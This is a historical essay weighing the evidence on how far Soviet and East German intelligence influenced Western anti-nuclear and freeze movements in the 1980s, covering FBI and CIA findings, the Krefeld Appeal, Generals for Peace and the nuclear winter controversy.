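
Boland asked the FBI for a fuller study, and the bureau finished a 29-page report in March 1983. C. W. Young, a Florida Republican on the committee, released an unclassified version on 25 March, while the House was debating a freeze resolution. The FBI did not believe that the Soviets had achieved "a dominant role" in the American peace and freeze movements, or that they "directly control or manipulate" them (Associated Press, in The Michigan Daily, 1983).

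This was the clearest official finding on Soviet control. It came from the agency responsible for catching Soviet agents in the United States, and it contradicted the president. Officials rarely gain much by doing that, so the finding deserves more weight than one that suited the White House.

The FBI also listed many Soviet attempts at influence. The KGB was cultivating religious figures and had collected biographical details about activists to see who might be open to recruitment. Soviet delegations had toured the country under the auspices of the National Council of American-Soviet Friendship, a front organisation, and attacked American positions on disarmament. The bureau said that the US Peace Council had "played an important role" in planning the June march. Young hoped readers would learn from this what tactics the Soviets used in pursuit of "world domination".

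The FBI limited its conclusion to the information it had, and the word "directly" left room for influence through people who did not know whom they were helping. These qualifications are reasons for some caution about the conclusion, but they are not evidence that hidden control existed.

### Denmark and Switzerland

The New York Times' *K.G.B. Officers Try to Infiltrate Antiwar Groups* (1983) described the Danish and Swiss cases as the best evidence Western counterintelligence officers had to offer. The same officers readily said that hundreds of thousands of people opposed nuclear weapons without being dupes of the KGB.

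The Danish case concerned Arne Herløv Petersen, a writer who, according to Barron, had been a KGB agent since 1970 and helped to organise a campaign for a Nordic nuclear-weapon-free zone. Petersen wrote a campaign advertisement that 150 Danish artists and intellectuals signed, and bought the newspaper space with KGB money. He also published KGB-written tracts under his own name. Danish counterintelligence officers watched him meet secretly 23 times with Vladimir Merkulov, a KGB major at the Soviet embassy who specialised in active measures. Merkulov was also active in the Danish Cooperation Committee for Peace and Security, which Barron called a Communist-dominated subsidiary of the World Peace Council. In Barron's account, the Danes arrested Petersen in October 1981 and expelled Merkulov.

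Danish prosecutors never brought Petersen to trial. A trial would have required them to produce their evidence about the money and allowed his lawyers to challenge it. Without one, the public had to rely on what the counterintelligence service was willing to disclose. The lack of a prosecution does not clear him, because governments sometimes drop such cases to protect their sources, and it can be hard to show that writing articles or placing advertisements is a crime. But in 1980 a French court did convict the journalist Pierre-Charles Pathé, who had spent about 20 years turning material from KGB officers into articles and used KGB funds to publish a newsletter.

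If the allegations against Petersen are true, they establish contact and payment, and show how a foreign service could secretly buy publicity for an opinion. They are much weaker evidence about the 150 signers. Barron did not claim that the signers knew where the money came from, and they may well have wanted a nuclear-free zone before anyone asked for their signatures. The advertisement could therefore have accurately stated their beliefs even though it deceived readers about who had paid for it.

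In April 1983 Switzerland closed the office of Novosti, a Soviet news agency, and expelled its correspondent. According to a chronology in the Reagan Library, the charge was "unacceptable interference in internal Swiss affairs", which included passing money and guidance to parts of the Swiss peace movement. Switzerland was neutral and not due to host any missiles, so it had less reason than NATO governments to exaggerate Soviet interference. The mention of guidance suggests an attempt to steer groups as well as pay them. The entry does not name the groups or include evidence that any of them changed its plans.

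### The $100 million estimate

Accounts of the Soviet effort often put its cost at about $100 million. The figure appears in the CIA's *Soviet Involvement in the West European Peace Movement*, an undated paper that cites Zagladin's interview of May 1982. The paper estimates that it would cost the US government over $100 million to duplicate the Soviet campaign against the neutron bomb in 1977 and 1978. It does not estimate what Moscow spent on that campaign, which preceded NATO's decision of December 1979. The figure is therefore not an estimate of Soviet spending against the Euromissiles, still less of money that Western peace groups received.

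A State Department paper on active measures, a copy of which is in the Reagan Library, outlines the campaign. In the summer of 1977, Soviet media attacked the weapon while peace councils and other groups staged protests. In January 1978, Brezhnev wrote to Western heads of government, and Soviet legislators and trade union officials sent similar letters to their Western counterparts. A series of conferences followed in February and March. People already on the Soviet payroll did much of this work.

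Duplicating such work at American salaries can cost far more than the Soviet state spent on it. Suppose, using invented salaries, that a campaign needs 1,000 people for a year. Hiring them in the United States at $30,000 each would cost $30 million. If the Soviet state paid the equivalent of $5,000 each, it would have spent $5 million on the same labour. A duplication cost is therefore not a record of what the Soviet state spent.

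The CIA's estimate for all Soviet propaganda, open and covert, was much larger. *Moscow and the Peace Offensive* (1982), a Heritage Foundation paper, cited the agency's figure of the equivalent of $3.3 billion a year. That spending included the news agency TASS and Radio Moscow's foreign service, which broadcast for 2,022 hours a week in 82 languages. Neither figure measures how much reached any peace group. The paper attacked the freeze campaign as useful to Soviet propagandists but accepted that "its roots are American".

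The CIA analysts who supplied the $100 million figure thought that Communist infiltration, funding and influence were "secondary factors" in the West European movement. They judged that strong antinuclear movements would probably have developed without Soviet help in every country due to host the missiles, except possibly Italy, where a powerful Communist Party made it hard to tell. They also gave non-Communist organisers more of the credit for the largest demonstrations, and said that conferences with Communist sponsors often failed to attract a broad range of groups. Their judgement was about where the movements came from, which is a separate question from whether Soviet efforts affected what governments did about the missiles.

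### The Mississippi Peace Cruise

When the US State Department published its 1987 report, the missiles had been in Europe for more than three years and American officials were worrying about subtler Soviet methods. One of their main examples was the Mississippi Peace Cruise, an eight-day steamboat trip from St. Paul to St. Louis in the summer of 1986. It followed the model of seven earlier peace cruises on the Volga that Americans had joined. The Soviet Peace Committee chose the Soviet passengers.

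The organisers said that the people on board had drafted a petition, the People's Peace Appeal. According to the State Department, a retired Soviet general, Mikhail Milshteyn, and several others had written it in Moscow months earlier. The department classed the petition as an active measure because of this deception and because it was meant to sway American opinion. The text called for a verifiable ban on nuclear tests, a freeze followed by reductions, a shift of money from military to human needs, and more contact between Americans and Soviets. It attracted little support from American organisations in 1986, but several large national groups, trade unions and elected officials endorsed it the following year. By February 1987 the National Council of American-Soviet Friendship claimed more than 200,000 signatures.

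If the State Department was right about the drafting, Soviet officials controlled the wording of this petition and hid this from many who signed it. That is stronger evidence of influence than contact alone, but it concerns only one document. Many Americans had been asking for a freeze since 1980, so a signature in 1987 does not show that the petition changed anyone's mind. The signers still had a legitimate complaint, because they thought ordinary citizens had written the petition together.

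A second example in the report is weaker. In April 1987, 55 Danes toured the United States as "Next Stop Nevada" to protest against American nuclear tests. The State Department noted that the World Peace Council's 1986 congress had discussed sending such a group, and that 15 of the 55 belonged to the Danish Communist Party or its youth organisation. It called the tour an active measure because the organisers had not made these connections clear. The evidence suggests that Communists helped to start the tour. But the department did not identify the other 40 travellers as Communists, and a dozen members of the Danish parliament had sent letters of support. The department did not show that any of these people had given up their own judgement.

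### The limits of the evidence

Outsiders could check only some of these findings. Zagladin had spoken to a newspaper, and American officials traced the Danish tour partly through Communist publications that anyone could buy. Claims about KGB officers and their contacts usually rested on surveillance or informants, and the agencies would not expose their sources. The State Department wrote in 1987 that Moscow's use of groups close to its fronts made it hard to give unclassified examples. Claims that outsiders could not check could still be true, and Soviet records that became available after 1991 confirmed the subsidies to the American Communist Party that O'Malley had described to the committee.

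Published figures also differed between sources. In the White House extracts, O'Malley says that the World Peace Council had affiliates in about 185 countries, whereas State Department analysts had counted 135 in June 1982. He put the crowd at the New York march at about 500,000, while the FBI put it at 750,000 in its report the following year. Neither discrepancy affects the main argument, but they are a reason to be wary of precise figures from the same sources.

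The Reagan administration also had policies to defend against the people it was investigating, who opposed its deployment of the missiles and later its missile defence programme. In its 1987 report, the State Department followed its account of the People's Peace Appeal with a point-by-point rebuttal, which included the argument that a freeze would preserve Soviet advantages. This doesn't discredit its account of who drafted the petition, but officials had an incentive to describe agreement with Moscow as a product of Soviet influence. That makes the substantial concessions by the CIA and the FBI more persuasive.

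Counterintelligence has its own bias. The FBI followed Soviet officers, so it tended to learn about activists when they met one, and it had much less reason to record the many meetings that no Soviet official attended. At Georgetown, the two Soviet guests Barron mentions made up less than 1 percent of those at the conference, but a file on Kapralov would naturally put him at the centre of it. Surveillance can also miss a Soviet suggestion that reaches a campaigner through two or three people, none of whom knows where it began.

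An agency can count meetings and sometimes trace money, but it cannot tell from either whether anyone changed their mind. The State Department wrote in 1981 that the neutron bomb campaign had "undoubtedly" had some impact on Western opinion, and in 1987 that active measures in the United States had met with "a fair degree of success". It gave no measurement to support either claim. The 1987 report also included an interview in which Levchenko said that most European peace movements now criticised the Soviet Union at least as sharply as the United States, which he called a defeat for Moscow.

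## What defectors and opened archives added

Before 1989, outsiders could see some of what Soviet officers did in the West but rarely what Moscow had told them to do. That changed within a few years, as East German citizens occupied the offices of their country's secret police (the Stasi), public archives took over the ruling party's files, and former KGB officers published documents and memoirs.

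These sources vary widely in quality. An order in a file is good evidence of what an official wanted. A memoir depends on what its author remembers and how he wants to be remembered, and some of the boldest claims came from officers repeating what colleagues had told them.

### The KGB's papers

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who had secretly worked for Britain since 1974, joined the KGB's London station in 1982 and escaped to the West in 1985. He and the historian Christopher Andrew later published many of Moscow's instructions to its stations abroad, beginning with *Instructions from the Centre* in 1991. Carrying out such instructions could achieve very little. Before the 1984 U.S. presidential election, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside the disinformation forever war*, Moscow told its three American stations to recruit agents in the campaign headquarters of either party. The KGB also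 spread the slogan "Reagan Means War" and staged at least one rally against Reagan, in San Francisco, but he won 49 of the 50 states.

The instructions also show that headquarters was frightened. From 1981 the KGB ran an operation called RYaN, a Russian abbreviation for a nuclear missile attack, to find signs that the West was about to strike first. Its officers in London had to watch for lights on late in government buildings and for unusual blood drives. Werner Grossmann, the last head of East German foreign intelligence, recalled that his service had reliable information that NATO would not use its manoeuvres as cover for an attack. Das Blättchen (2026), a German political magazine, quotes his complaint that his Soviet colleagues stayed sceptical. So some of the Soviet officials who warned Western audiences that nuclear war was close probably believed it.

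Gordievsky's most relevant evidence concerned Britain. In 1983 MI5 and MI6 used it to brief Margaret Thatcher about Soviet contacts with the peace movement. According to Andrew's official history of MI5, it indicated that the KGB and the Soviet embassy had little effective contact with the movement. Gordievsky was working inside the KGB's London station when the protests were at their height, and he had every reason to tell the British about any successful penetration he knew of. He could not speak with the same authority about other countries.

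Vasili Mitrokhin, an archivist in the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate, secretly took notes from its files for more than ten years and brought the notes to Britain in 1992. Christopher Andrew published a first volume based on them in 1999. Historians value the notes highly, but Russia has kept the original documents closed, so readers have to trust Mitrokhin's copying and his choice of what to copy.

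Stolen files and defectors' accounts give a fair picture of the KGB's effort. Service A, its active measures unit, grew from about 50 officers at headquarters in 1975 to 80 in 1985, according to the historical study *What's Old Is New Again*. Political officers abroad were supposed to spend about a quarter of their time on active measures, and in April 1982 the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, made them a duty of every foreign intelligence officer. According to Soviet Central Committee figures reported by Engelsberg Ideas, the KGB funded or sponsored 4,865 articles and 3,000 conferences and exhibitions in 1981. That is about 13 articles a day worldwide, including the Soviet press, and the KGB could count an article whether or not anyone read it.

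### Memory and hearsay

Oleg Kalugin, a KGB general, ran foreign counterintelligence for most of the 1970s. In a 1998 interview for CNN, he listed the campaigns against the neutron bomb and against American missiles in Europe among the KGB's active measures. He was well placed to know about the neutron bomb campaign of 1977 and 1978. But the KGB moved him to a domestic post in Leningrad in 1980, so he is a weaker witness to the protests against the missiles.

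Stanislav Lunev, an officer of Soviet military intelligence (the GRU) who defected in 1992, went much further. He wrote in his autobiography that the GRU and the KGB had helped to fund "just about every antiwar movement and organization in America and abroad". He put Soviet spending on American opposition to the Vietnam War at $1 billion, but named no organisation that had received any of it. He was a young officer during that war and had no known part in such payments. The sum is also hard to believe, because the American Communist Party, Moscow's closest ally in the country, received about $3 million a year in its best-funded years, in the late 1980s.

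Sergei Tretyakov defected from New York in 2000 and told his story to the journalist Pete Earley, who published it in *Comrade J* in 2008. Tretyakov said that the Soviet Peace Committee had organised and funded demonstrations in Europe against American bases. Vadim Zagladin's 1982 interview about the Soviet Peace Fund supports part of this. Tretyakov also said that the KGB had invented the theory of nuclear winter, a claim that can be checked against the scientific record.

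### The Krefeld Appeal

West Germany is the best-documented case because historians can read original East German files. East Germany's ruling party, the Socialist Unity Party (SED), kept minutes and reports on its work in the West, and most of them survived. But the Stasi's foreign intelligence service, the HVA, destroyed most of its files in 1990, so historians often have to piece together its operations from surviving fragments and the recollections of former officers.

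The SED's main ally in West Germany was the German Communist Party (DKP), which had about 40,000 members and won 0.2 percent of the vote in 1980. East Germany gave it tens of millions of marks a year. The DKP worked through allied organisations whose links to it were less obvious. One was the German Peace Union (DFU), a small party that SED envoys and West German communists founded in 1960 and that the SED financed. Another was the Committee for Peace, Disarmament and Cooperation (KOFAZ). Pahl-Rugenstein, a Cologne publishing house, gave KOFAZ free offices and employed two of its leading organisers as editors, which let the SED pay them for political work without attracting attention.

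In early 1980 a DFU delegation went to Moscow to meet the Soviet Peace Committee. That spring the DFU rented the largest room in a hall in Krefeld for a November forum on the danger of nuclear war. Officially, its executive decided to hold the forum only on 13 September. A political journal then published an invitation as the spontaneous appeal of five individuals, including the well-known pastor Martin Niemöller, though its wording was almost identical to a text the DFU had already adopted. The DFU also moved its own congress to nearby Duisburg and finished it in five hours so that delegates could go straight on to Krefeld. Archivportal-D's *9. Ordentlicher Unionstag, 15. Nov. 1980 in Duisburg* lists the DFU's papers from that congress, which include preparations for the forum and material from the DKP, the East German Peace Council and the World Peace Council.

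Josef Weber, one of the DFU's directors, presented the Krefeld Appeal to about 1,000 invited guests. It asked the West German government to withdraw its consent to the new American missiles but asked nothing of the Soviet Union. Weber kept the signature lists in his office and received donations through an account in his own name. The campaign claimed to have collected four million signatures over the next three years. Outsiders could not inspect the lists, and the historian Gerhard Wettig suspects that the organisers sometimes counted the signature of an organisation's leader as the signatures of all its members.

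The records show that a group dependent on East German money planned the forum, concealed its role and ran the petition afterwards. The FBI never found anything comparable in the American freeze campaign.

The appeal also had prominent supporters who were not communists. Petra Kelly, a leader of the new Green party, and Gert Bastian, a general who had just given up his command in the West German army, helped to launch it, and their support took it well beyond the DFU's usual audience. They left the initiative in January 1984, but even then Bastian denied that communists had controlled it and called for more cooperation with them (Nehring and Ziemann 2012, *Do all paths lead to Moscow?*). Some supporters clearly knew that they were working with communists and thought it worthwhile. Few of the people who signed in the street can have known that communists had helped to organise it.

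The petition's organisers made up a small part of the wider movement. In a survey cited by Nehring and Ziemann, 2.7 percent of West German adults, or about 1.2 million people, described themselves as active in the peace movement. If every member of the DKP had been among them, communists would have made up about 3 percent of the activists. The demonstration in Bonn on 10 October 1981 drew some 300,000 people. Almost 700 groups supported it, and only a minority of them had ties to the DKP.

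Communists had more influence on the movement's central coordinating committee. The DKP had no seat of its own there, but by one historian's count KOFAZ and allied groups held a majority. Small, disciplined organisations often gain influence on committees because their members attend every meeting and vote together.

### Generals for Peace

In 1981 Pahl-Rugenstein published a book of interviews with eight retired generals and admirals from eight NATO countries, who criticised the alliance's nuclear policy. The interviewer, Gerhard Kade, was an economist who had turned to peace research. He later organised the officers as Generals for Peace and Disarmament, which eventually had 17 members. According to a sympathetic article in Das Blättchen, the generals wanted Soviet as well as American troops to leave Europe and both superpowers to stop developing new nuclear weapons.

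Markus Wolf, who ran the HVA until 1986, described in his memoirs how it supported the generals' group. According to Wolf, his officers approached Kade shortly after the group was founded and gave him the codename "Super". Kade said that 100,000 marks a year, then about $40,000, would help greatly with publicity. Wolf approved the money, and an East German research institute passed it on as a donation. Wolf thought the generals were too independent to manipulate easily and that Kade had to argue for his ideas like anyone else, but he could still recognise the HVA's influence in some of their statements.

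Günter Bohnsack, a former HVA disinformation officer, said in 2004 that the KGB and the Stasi had come up with the idea for the group, as one of several operations against the NATO missiles. He had earlier claimed part of the credit for himself. If Bohnsack was right, East Germany created the group, whereas in Wolf's version it paid for one that already existed.

Neither Wolf nor Bohnsack is a reliable witness. Wolf described Kade as a former naval officer and a historian in Hamburg, but Kade had been a professor of economics in Darmstadt. Das Blättchen suggests that Wolf confused two people. Bohnsack had spent his career deceiving journalists and, like Leonov with his 50,000 demonstrators, had a motive to take credit. A former employee of the institute that handled the money gave the magazine a third version, in which there was no fixed annual sum and the institute covered particular costs,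 such as meetings and publications, when it received proof of them.

The same institute had already commissioned a book from Kade, published in 1980, which argued that the Soviet threat was a lie. East German officials were therefore working with him before the generals came together, which counts against Wolf's chronology. This makes it more likely that the officials helped found the group, though it does not prove Bohnsack's account. German federal prosecutors reportedly concluded in 1993 that the HVA had initiated the group, but they later dropped the matter from their espionage case against Wolf.

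Kade must have known that East Germans were helping to pay. The generals may have known that an East German institute was covering some of their costs, but no published evidence shows they knew an intelligence service was behind it. Michael Harbottle, a British brigadier in the group, said nobody had put words into their mouths in a film that East German documentary makers produced about them. The generals had served for decades and could form their own opinions on nuclear weapons. When the House of Lords discussed the group in October 1984, one peer said many of its proposals were almost identical to those of the Labour opposition.

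East Germany's money was well spent, because retired NATO commanders were much more persuasive than communists. The SED's journal, Neuer Weg (1982), partly credited such officers with spreading the view that the United States was to blame for the arms race. But the journal was written for party members and had no way of measuring whether the generals had changed anyone's mind.

### The historians' dispute

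Michael Ploetz and Hans-Peter Müller used the East German files in a 2004 study of whether the peace movement was remote-controlled. In a favourable review, *Die letzte sowjetische Offensive im Kalten Krieg*, Wettig accepted that communists had never dominated the protest groups. But he argued that they had strongly influenced several important choices, above all the rule that the groups would act only on demands that all of them accepted.

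That rule gave every group a veto. If 29 of the 30 groups planning a demonstration wanted to demand the removal of the SS-20s as well as the cancellation of the American missiles, the thirtieth could keep the SS-20s off the list of demands by refusing to agree. According to Wettig, this is how the movement came to direct nearly all its protests against NATO and to marginalise activists who wanted to work with dissidents in the East. His argument is plausible because it doesn't require communists to be numerous or anyone else to be dishonest.

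In 2009 Wettig argued more broadly in *Cold War History*, using Soviet documents, that the protests resulted from a campaign Moscow had designed to put public pressure on Western governments. Party decisions from 1979 and 1980 show that Soviet leaders wanted such a campaign. In the German case, Wettig also wrote that Soviet officials gave "precise instructions" to DFU representatives and that Weber probably had a direct line to Moscow. The claim about Weber is an inference based partly on a Soviet decoration he later received.

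Nehring and Ziemann did not dispute the documents, but they objected that Wettig had mistaken Soviet officials' intentions for achievements and adopted the Kremlin's own view of its importance. They traced the movement to sources that Moscow did not control. In the mid-1970s, conservative villagers at Wyhl in Baden had occupied the site of a planned nuclear reactor. In 1978 a Protestant group called Living Without Armaments began asking people to pledge to live without the protection of weapons, and 25,000 had done so by 1983. Fear of nuclear war was common even among supporters of the NATO decision. One of them, General Wolfgang Altenburg, admitted in 1981 that he often felt sick and depressed.

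Nehring and Ziemann also made an argument about timing that is hard to answer. East Germany had been trying to influence West German politics since 1949, but earlier peace movements had kept their distance from communists. If the effort was much the same in 1960 and 1981, it cannot by itself explain why so many more people marched in 1981, or why they were now willing to march beside communists. Nehring and Ziemann attribute the change to distrust of both superpowers, fear of the Reagan administration, and a growing feeling that parliaments and experts were making decisions about survival without consulting the public.

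Wettig himself supplied some evidence for their side. He wrote that the protests in West Germany and the Netherlands in the early 1980s had succeeded beyond Moscow's expectations, which would be odd if Moscow had been directing them. He contrasted these countries with Italy and France, which he said stayed quiet because the Communist parties there gave the protests no organisational or financial support. The comparison is weak because hundreds of thousands of people marched in Rome in 1981 and again in 1983, and France was not due to host the missiles.

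*Der Kreml und die Friedensbewegung Anfang der achtziger Jahre* (2012), a reply from Wettig's side, conceded that most protesters did not share Moscow's views. According to its abstract, the decisive question was how far the movement had let itself be used and had in effect supported Soviet aims against NATO, even against its own intentions. This is the realist argument about relative advantage. It doesn't depend on Soviet control, so files about Soviet instructions can't settle it.

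The evidence supports Wettig on the Krefeld Appeal but his critics on the movement as a whole. The consensus rule is harder to judge. Communists used it to keep criticism of the Soviet Union out of joint demands, but many other West Germans had good reason to focus on the missiles their own parliament could refuse. Without the rule, the demands might have been more balanced, and the crowds might have been about the same size.

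Thomas Rid's *Active Measures* (2020), a history of disinformation, covers the campaign against the missiles at length. *The Secret History of Disinformation and Political Warfare*, a review of the book in Diplomatic Courier, highlights how much Moscow used allied services such as the Stasi. Rid warns that nobody, including the officers who ran such operations, could measure their effect well, and that the officers' agencies had an interest in exaggerating it. *What's Old Is New Again* examines different operations, on race relations and AIDS, and concludes that Soviet disinformation in the United States only magnified existing divisions. Ladislav Bittman, a Czechoslovak disinformation officer who defected, described this as deliberate. He ignored people with firm beliefs and concentrated on those in the middle, because he thought they could still be swayed.

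### Did the KGB invent nuclear winter?

Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war would block sunlight and chill the Earth for months or years. Tretyakov said the KGB had faked the data behind it to turn Western publics against the Pershing II. He also said KGB influence was behind the first peer-reviewed paper on nuclear winter, "Twilight at Noon", which Paul Crutzen and John Birks published in 1982. Tretyakov was in his mid-twenties at the time and did not claim to have worked on the operation. Nobody has published a document that supports his account.

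The paper's history doesn't support his claim either. *Ambio*, a journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, commissioned it for a special issue on the consequences of nuclear war. Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist, had studied smoke from burning vegetation in the tropics. He and Birks first looked at damage to the ozone layer, then realised that smoke might matter more. They estimated how much sunlight it would block but did not calculate how far temperatures would fall.

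Five American scientists, including Carl Sagan, made that calculation by adapting methods some of them had used to study dust storms on Mars and the effects of volcanic eruptions. They estimated that a 5,000-megaton war could lower inland temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. Sagan announced the results at the end of October 1983, three weeks before the West German parliament approved the missiles, and the full paper appeared in *Science* in December, after the first Pershings had arrived. This timing casts doubt on the claim that the KGB planned the theory to stop the missiles.

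Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov published a computer simulation of nuclear winter in 1983, using a climate model that Aleksandrov had adapted from an American one. Soviet officials publicised the theory eagerly, and by 1985 some Western scientists suspected, probably correctly, that Moscow was promoting it to help antinuclear groups. But in a study for the Pentagon that year, the analyst Leon Gouré found that Soviet researchers had relied largely on American data and models. His finding is evidence against the claim that Western scientists built the theory on faked Soviet data.

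Western researchers have also tested the theory without relying on Soviet results. The American calculation of 1983 treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds and no oceans to supply heat. In 1986 the American researchers Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, which became known as "nuclear autumn". In 2007 Stenchikov, who had by then moved to the United States, worked with Alan Robock and Luke Oman on a study that used a NASA climate model. They found that a full-scale nuclear war could cool the world by an average of 7 to 8°C for several years.

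Scientists still disagree about how much soot burning cities would produce and how high it would rise. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would reach the upper atmosphere to cause lasting global cooling. Robock and his colleagues disputed the simulation's assumptions about the fires. Someone who dismissed nuclear winter in 1985 because Moscow was promoting it would have been right to doubt the first temperature estimates, but for the wrong reason, since Thompson and Schneider found the weakness in those estimates by building a better model.

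## What the peace movements' own records show

Historians have used the campaigns' own letters, pamphlets and minutes, as well as Soviet and East German files, to learn where the protesters got their ideas and how they responded when Moscow approached them. Two of the main histories are Lawrence Wittner's *Toward Nuclear Abolition* and Henry Maar's *Freeze!*, which is about the American campaign. Wittner sympathises with the activists, and his publisher, Stanford University Press, calls his book the "inspiring, dramatic story" of how they helped to curb the arms race. His sympathy may lead him to give them too much credit, but it matters less when he is establishing who proposed what and when.

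### Forsberg's proposal

Antinuclear campaigning had almost died out by the early 1970s. *The Forgotten Years of the World Nuclear Disarmament Movement, 1975–78* (Wittner 2003) dates its revival to the years before NATO decided on its new missiles. According to Evangelista, the Americans who took it up included veterans of the civil rights and anti-Vietnam War movements, older "Ban the Bomb" campaigners and critics of nuclear power.

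Randall Forsberg, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had been speaking to peace groups since 1975. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes how she arrived at her proposal for a nuclear freeze. In mid-1979 she suggested that the groups unite behind two aims, a freeze and an end to military intervention abroad. By December, when she addressed the annual meeting of Mobilization for Survival, a large antinuclear organisation, she had dropped the second aim. Her listeners were already campaigning for a unilateral US halt to the production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Forsberg recalled telling them that if they made the halt bilateral, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you".

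Forsberg began drafting the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" later that month. Her own research institute published it in April 1980 with three religious peace groups: the American Friends Service Committee (a Quaker body), Clergy and Laity Concerned, and the Fellowship of Reconciliation. In a passage Lovely quotes, she explained that most people avoided campaigns against single weapons because these involved technical arguments and unilateral measures.

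Forsberg's change to the demand is stronger evidence than any date against Barron's claim that the freeze began with Brezhnev. American peace groups were already asking the United States to stop alone, which would have suited Moscow very well. Forsberg persuaded the groups to ask the same of the Soviet Union because she wanted to win over American voters. The Call assumed that the superpowers were roughly equal, but Soviet leaders could still have welcomed a freeze if critics were right that the Soviet Union was ahead.

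Dropping opposition to military intervention also had a drawback. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that same December, and a campaign against intervention would have had to condemn them. A campaign only about weapons could avoid the subject, and its critics noticed when it did.

Forsberg and another activist, George Sommaripa, planned a campaign for 1980 to 1984 that would win over peace organisations, then major interest groups, then "Middle America", and only after that enter electoral politics. But Randy Kehler, who had resisted the Vietnam draft, and other activists in western Massachusetts put the freeze on the ballot in three state Senate districts as early as November 1980. Lovely reports that 59 percent of voters approved it in districts that Reagan carried the same day, so some of them probably voted for both.

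Maar concluded that religious groups were the freeze's most significant backers and called the Catholic bishops' conference its "moral backbone". The FBI reported that the KGB was cultivating religious figures. But the religious groups that published the Call had been working against nuclear weapons before Forsberg approached them, and had their own reasons for doing so.

### Communists in the coalitions

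Campaigners had been arguing about communist involvement for decades. In 1960 the American group SANE barred communists from membership under pressure from a senator, and lost some supporters as a result. Two years later, Western and Soviet delegates clashed at a World Peace Council congress in Moscow. Forty nonaligned organisations then set up their own international federation and did not invite Soviet delegates to it.

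The organisers of the June 1982 march in New York were less strict, and let the US Peace Council help with the planning. This did not make their other partners loyal to Moscow. That summer 16 American organisations, including SANE, Mobilization for Survival and the Fellowship of Reconciliation, protested to Brezhnev about the detention of independent peace activists in Moscow. In their appeal, reprinted in *Moscow Independent Peace Group* (Stead and Grunberg, 1982), they invoked the June march and said the detentions contradicted the Soviet claim to be "peace-loving". The US Peace Council was not on the list of signers, which its organisers described as still in formation.

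Letting communists take part caused more trouble in West Germany. On 4 April 1982, representatives of 37 groups met in Bonn to plan a demonstration against a visit by Reagan. They rejected resolutions criticising Soviet conduct in Poland and Afghanistan, then voted by a large majority to condemn American actions in Central America, the Middle East and southern Africa. The Greens, who had taken part, complained publicly that communists had dominated the meeting and called it "scandalous". The Soviet exile Vladimir Bukovsky cited the episode in *The Peace Movement and the USSR*, an essay published in the American magazine *Commentary* in May 1982.

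The Greens' complaint, which came from inside the German movement, supports Wettig's view that communists shaped some of the movement's joint demands. It also shows that communists could not keep their partners quiet about that influence.

In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) accepted Communist Party members, some of whom helped to lead it. Bukovsky searched its publications in 1981 and found an official booklet that named many American missiles but never mentioned the Soviet SS-20. He later learned that CND had decided to mention the SS-20 after heated debates, against the wishes of many of its leaders. He told this story to discredit those leaders, but if he was right, they had lost the argument, which would be strange in an organisation that Communists controlled.

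### European Nuclear Disarmament

The historian E. P. Thompson and a group of veteran campaigners launched the Appeal for European Nuclear Disarmament in April 1980, the same month as Forsberg's Call. They blamed governments on both sides for the arms race and wanted to free all of Europe from nuclear weapons. They wrote that citizens should learn to be loyal "not to 'East' or 'West', but to each other". END, the British group that grew out of the appeal, had the slogan "no cruise, no Pershing II, no SS 20s".

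END also tried to find partners in the Soviet bloc. Wittner (2015) describes in *Détente from Below* how END members and their allies, especially the Dutch churches' peace council, visited independent activists, publicised their work and brought them supplies. In September 1982 Thompson spoke to about 80 young Hungarians in a private flat in Budapest. The authorities tolerated their group until 1983, when police closed its international peace camp and expelled the foreigners. In Czechoslovakia, the human rights group Charter 77 at first distrusted Western campaigners who talked about peace but not political freedom. After long discussions its members changed their minds, and in 1983 they helped circulate petitions against Soviet-bloc missiles in their own country.

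END was not typical of the Western peace movement, so its record cannot represent the movement as a whole. Burke writes in *European Nuclear Disarmament* (2004) that most Western peace groups were nonaligned, but that some doubted the value of working with independent groups in the East. In Britain, END acted mainly as a pressure group on CND, which was much larger.

END's policy was to talk with anyone, including Soviet officials, provided that the discussion was honest and covered Afghanistan, Poland and the SS-20s. It openly opposed the World Peace Council's attempts to manipulate the European movement.

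In December 1982, Yuri Zhukov of the Soviet Peace Committee wrote to Western peace groups to attack the convention that END and its allies were planning for West Berlin the following May. He accused the organisers of trying to split the movement and repeated the usual Soviet objection to the "equal responsibility" thesis. The convention went ahead, but East Germany stopped its citizens from attending, so some of the West German participants crossed into East Berlin and met them in a private home.

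Soviet officials were much friendlier to CND. On 20 July 1982 CND publicly protested the arrest of two peace activists in Moscow. Three days later, following a visit by a CND delegation, Kharkhardin told CND's chairwoman that he hoped for closer collaboration (*Letter, O. Kharkhardin, Vice-President of the Soviet Peace Committee, to Joan Ruddock*, 1982). In October 1983 Zhukov invited CND to help prevent the deployment of cruise and Pershing missiles (*Letter, Yuri Zhukov to Members of the CND*, 1983), and he renewed the offer in a December letter to Bruce Kent.

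Zhukov would hardly have needed to denounce END in public or keep courting CND if he could have given them orders. But the invitations also show that he valued the campaign against American weapons, since he asked for CND's help with that even though it opposed nuclear weapons in general.

### The Moscow Trust Group

On 4 June 1982, eleven Muscovites told Western reporters that they had formed the Group to Establish Trust Between the USSR and the USA. Their spokesman was Sergei Batovrin, a young artist and the son of a Soviet diplomat. They proposed exchanges of schoolchildren, televised debates between the two governments in which the public could phone in questions, and a nuclear-free Moscow. They insisted that they were not dissidents and that they supported Soviet policy on disarmament.

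The authorities began to crack down on 12 June, the day of the great march in New York. In July they jailed two of the group's members, Yuri Medvedkov and Yuri Khronopulo, for 15 days for "hooliganism". In August they confined Batovrin to a psychiatric hospital for about a month and forced him to take drugs. In October they arrested Oleg Radzinsky for anti-Soviet propaganda, which carried up to seven years in prison and five in exile.

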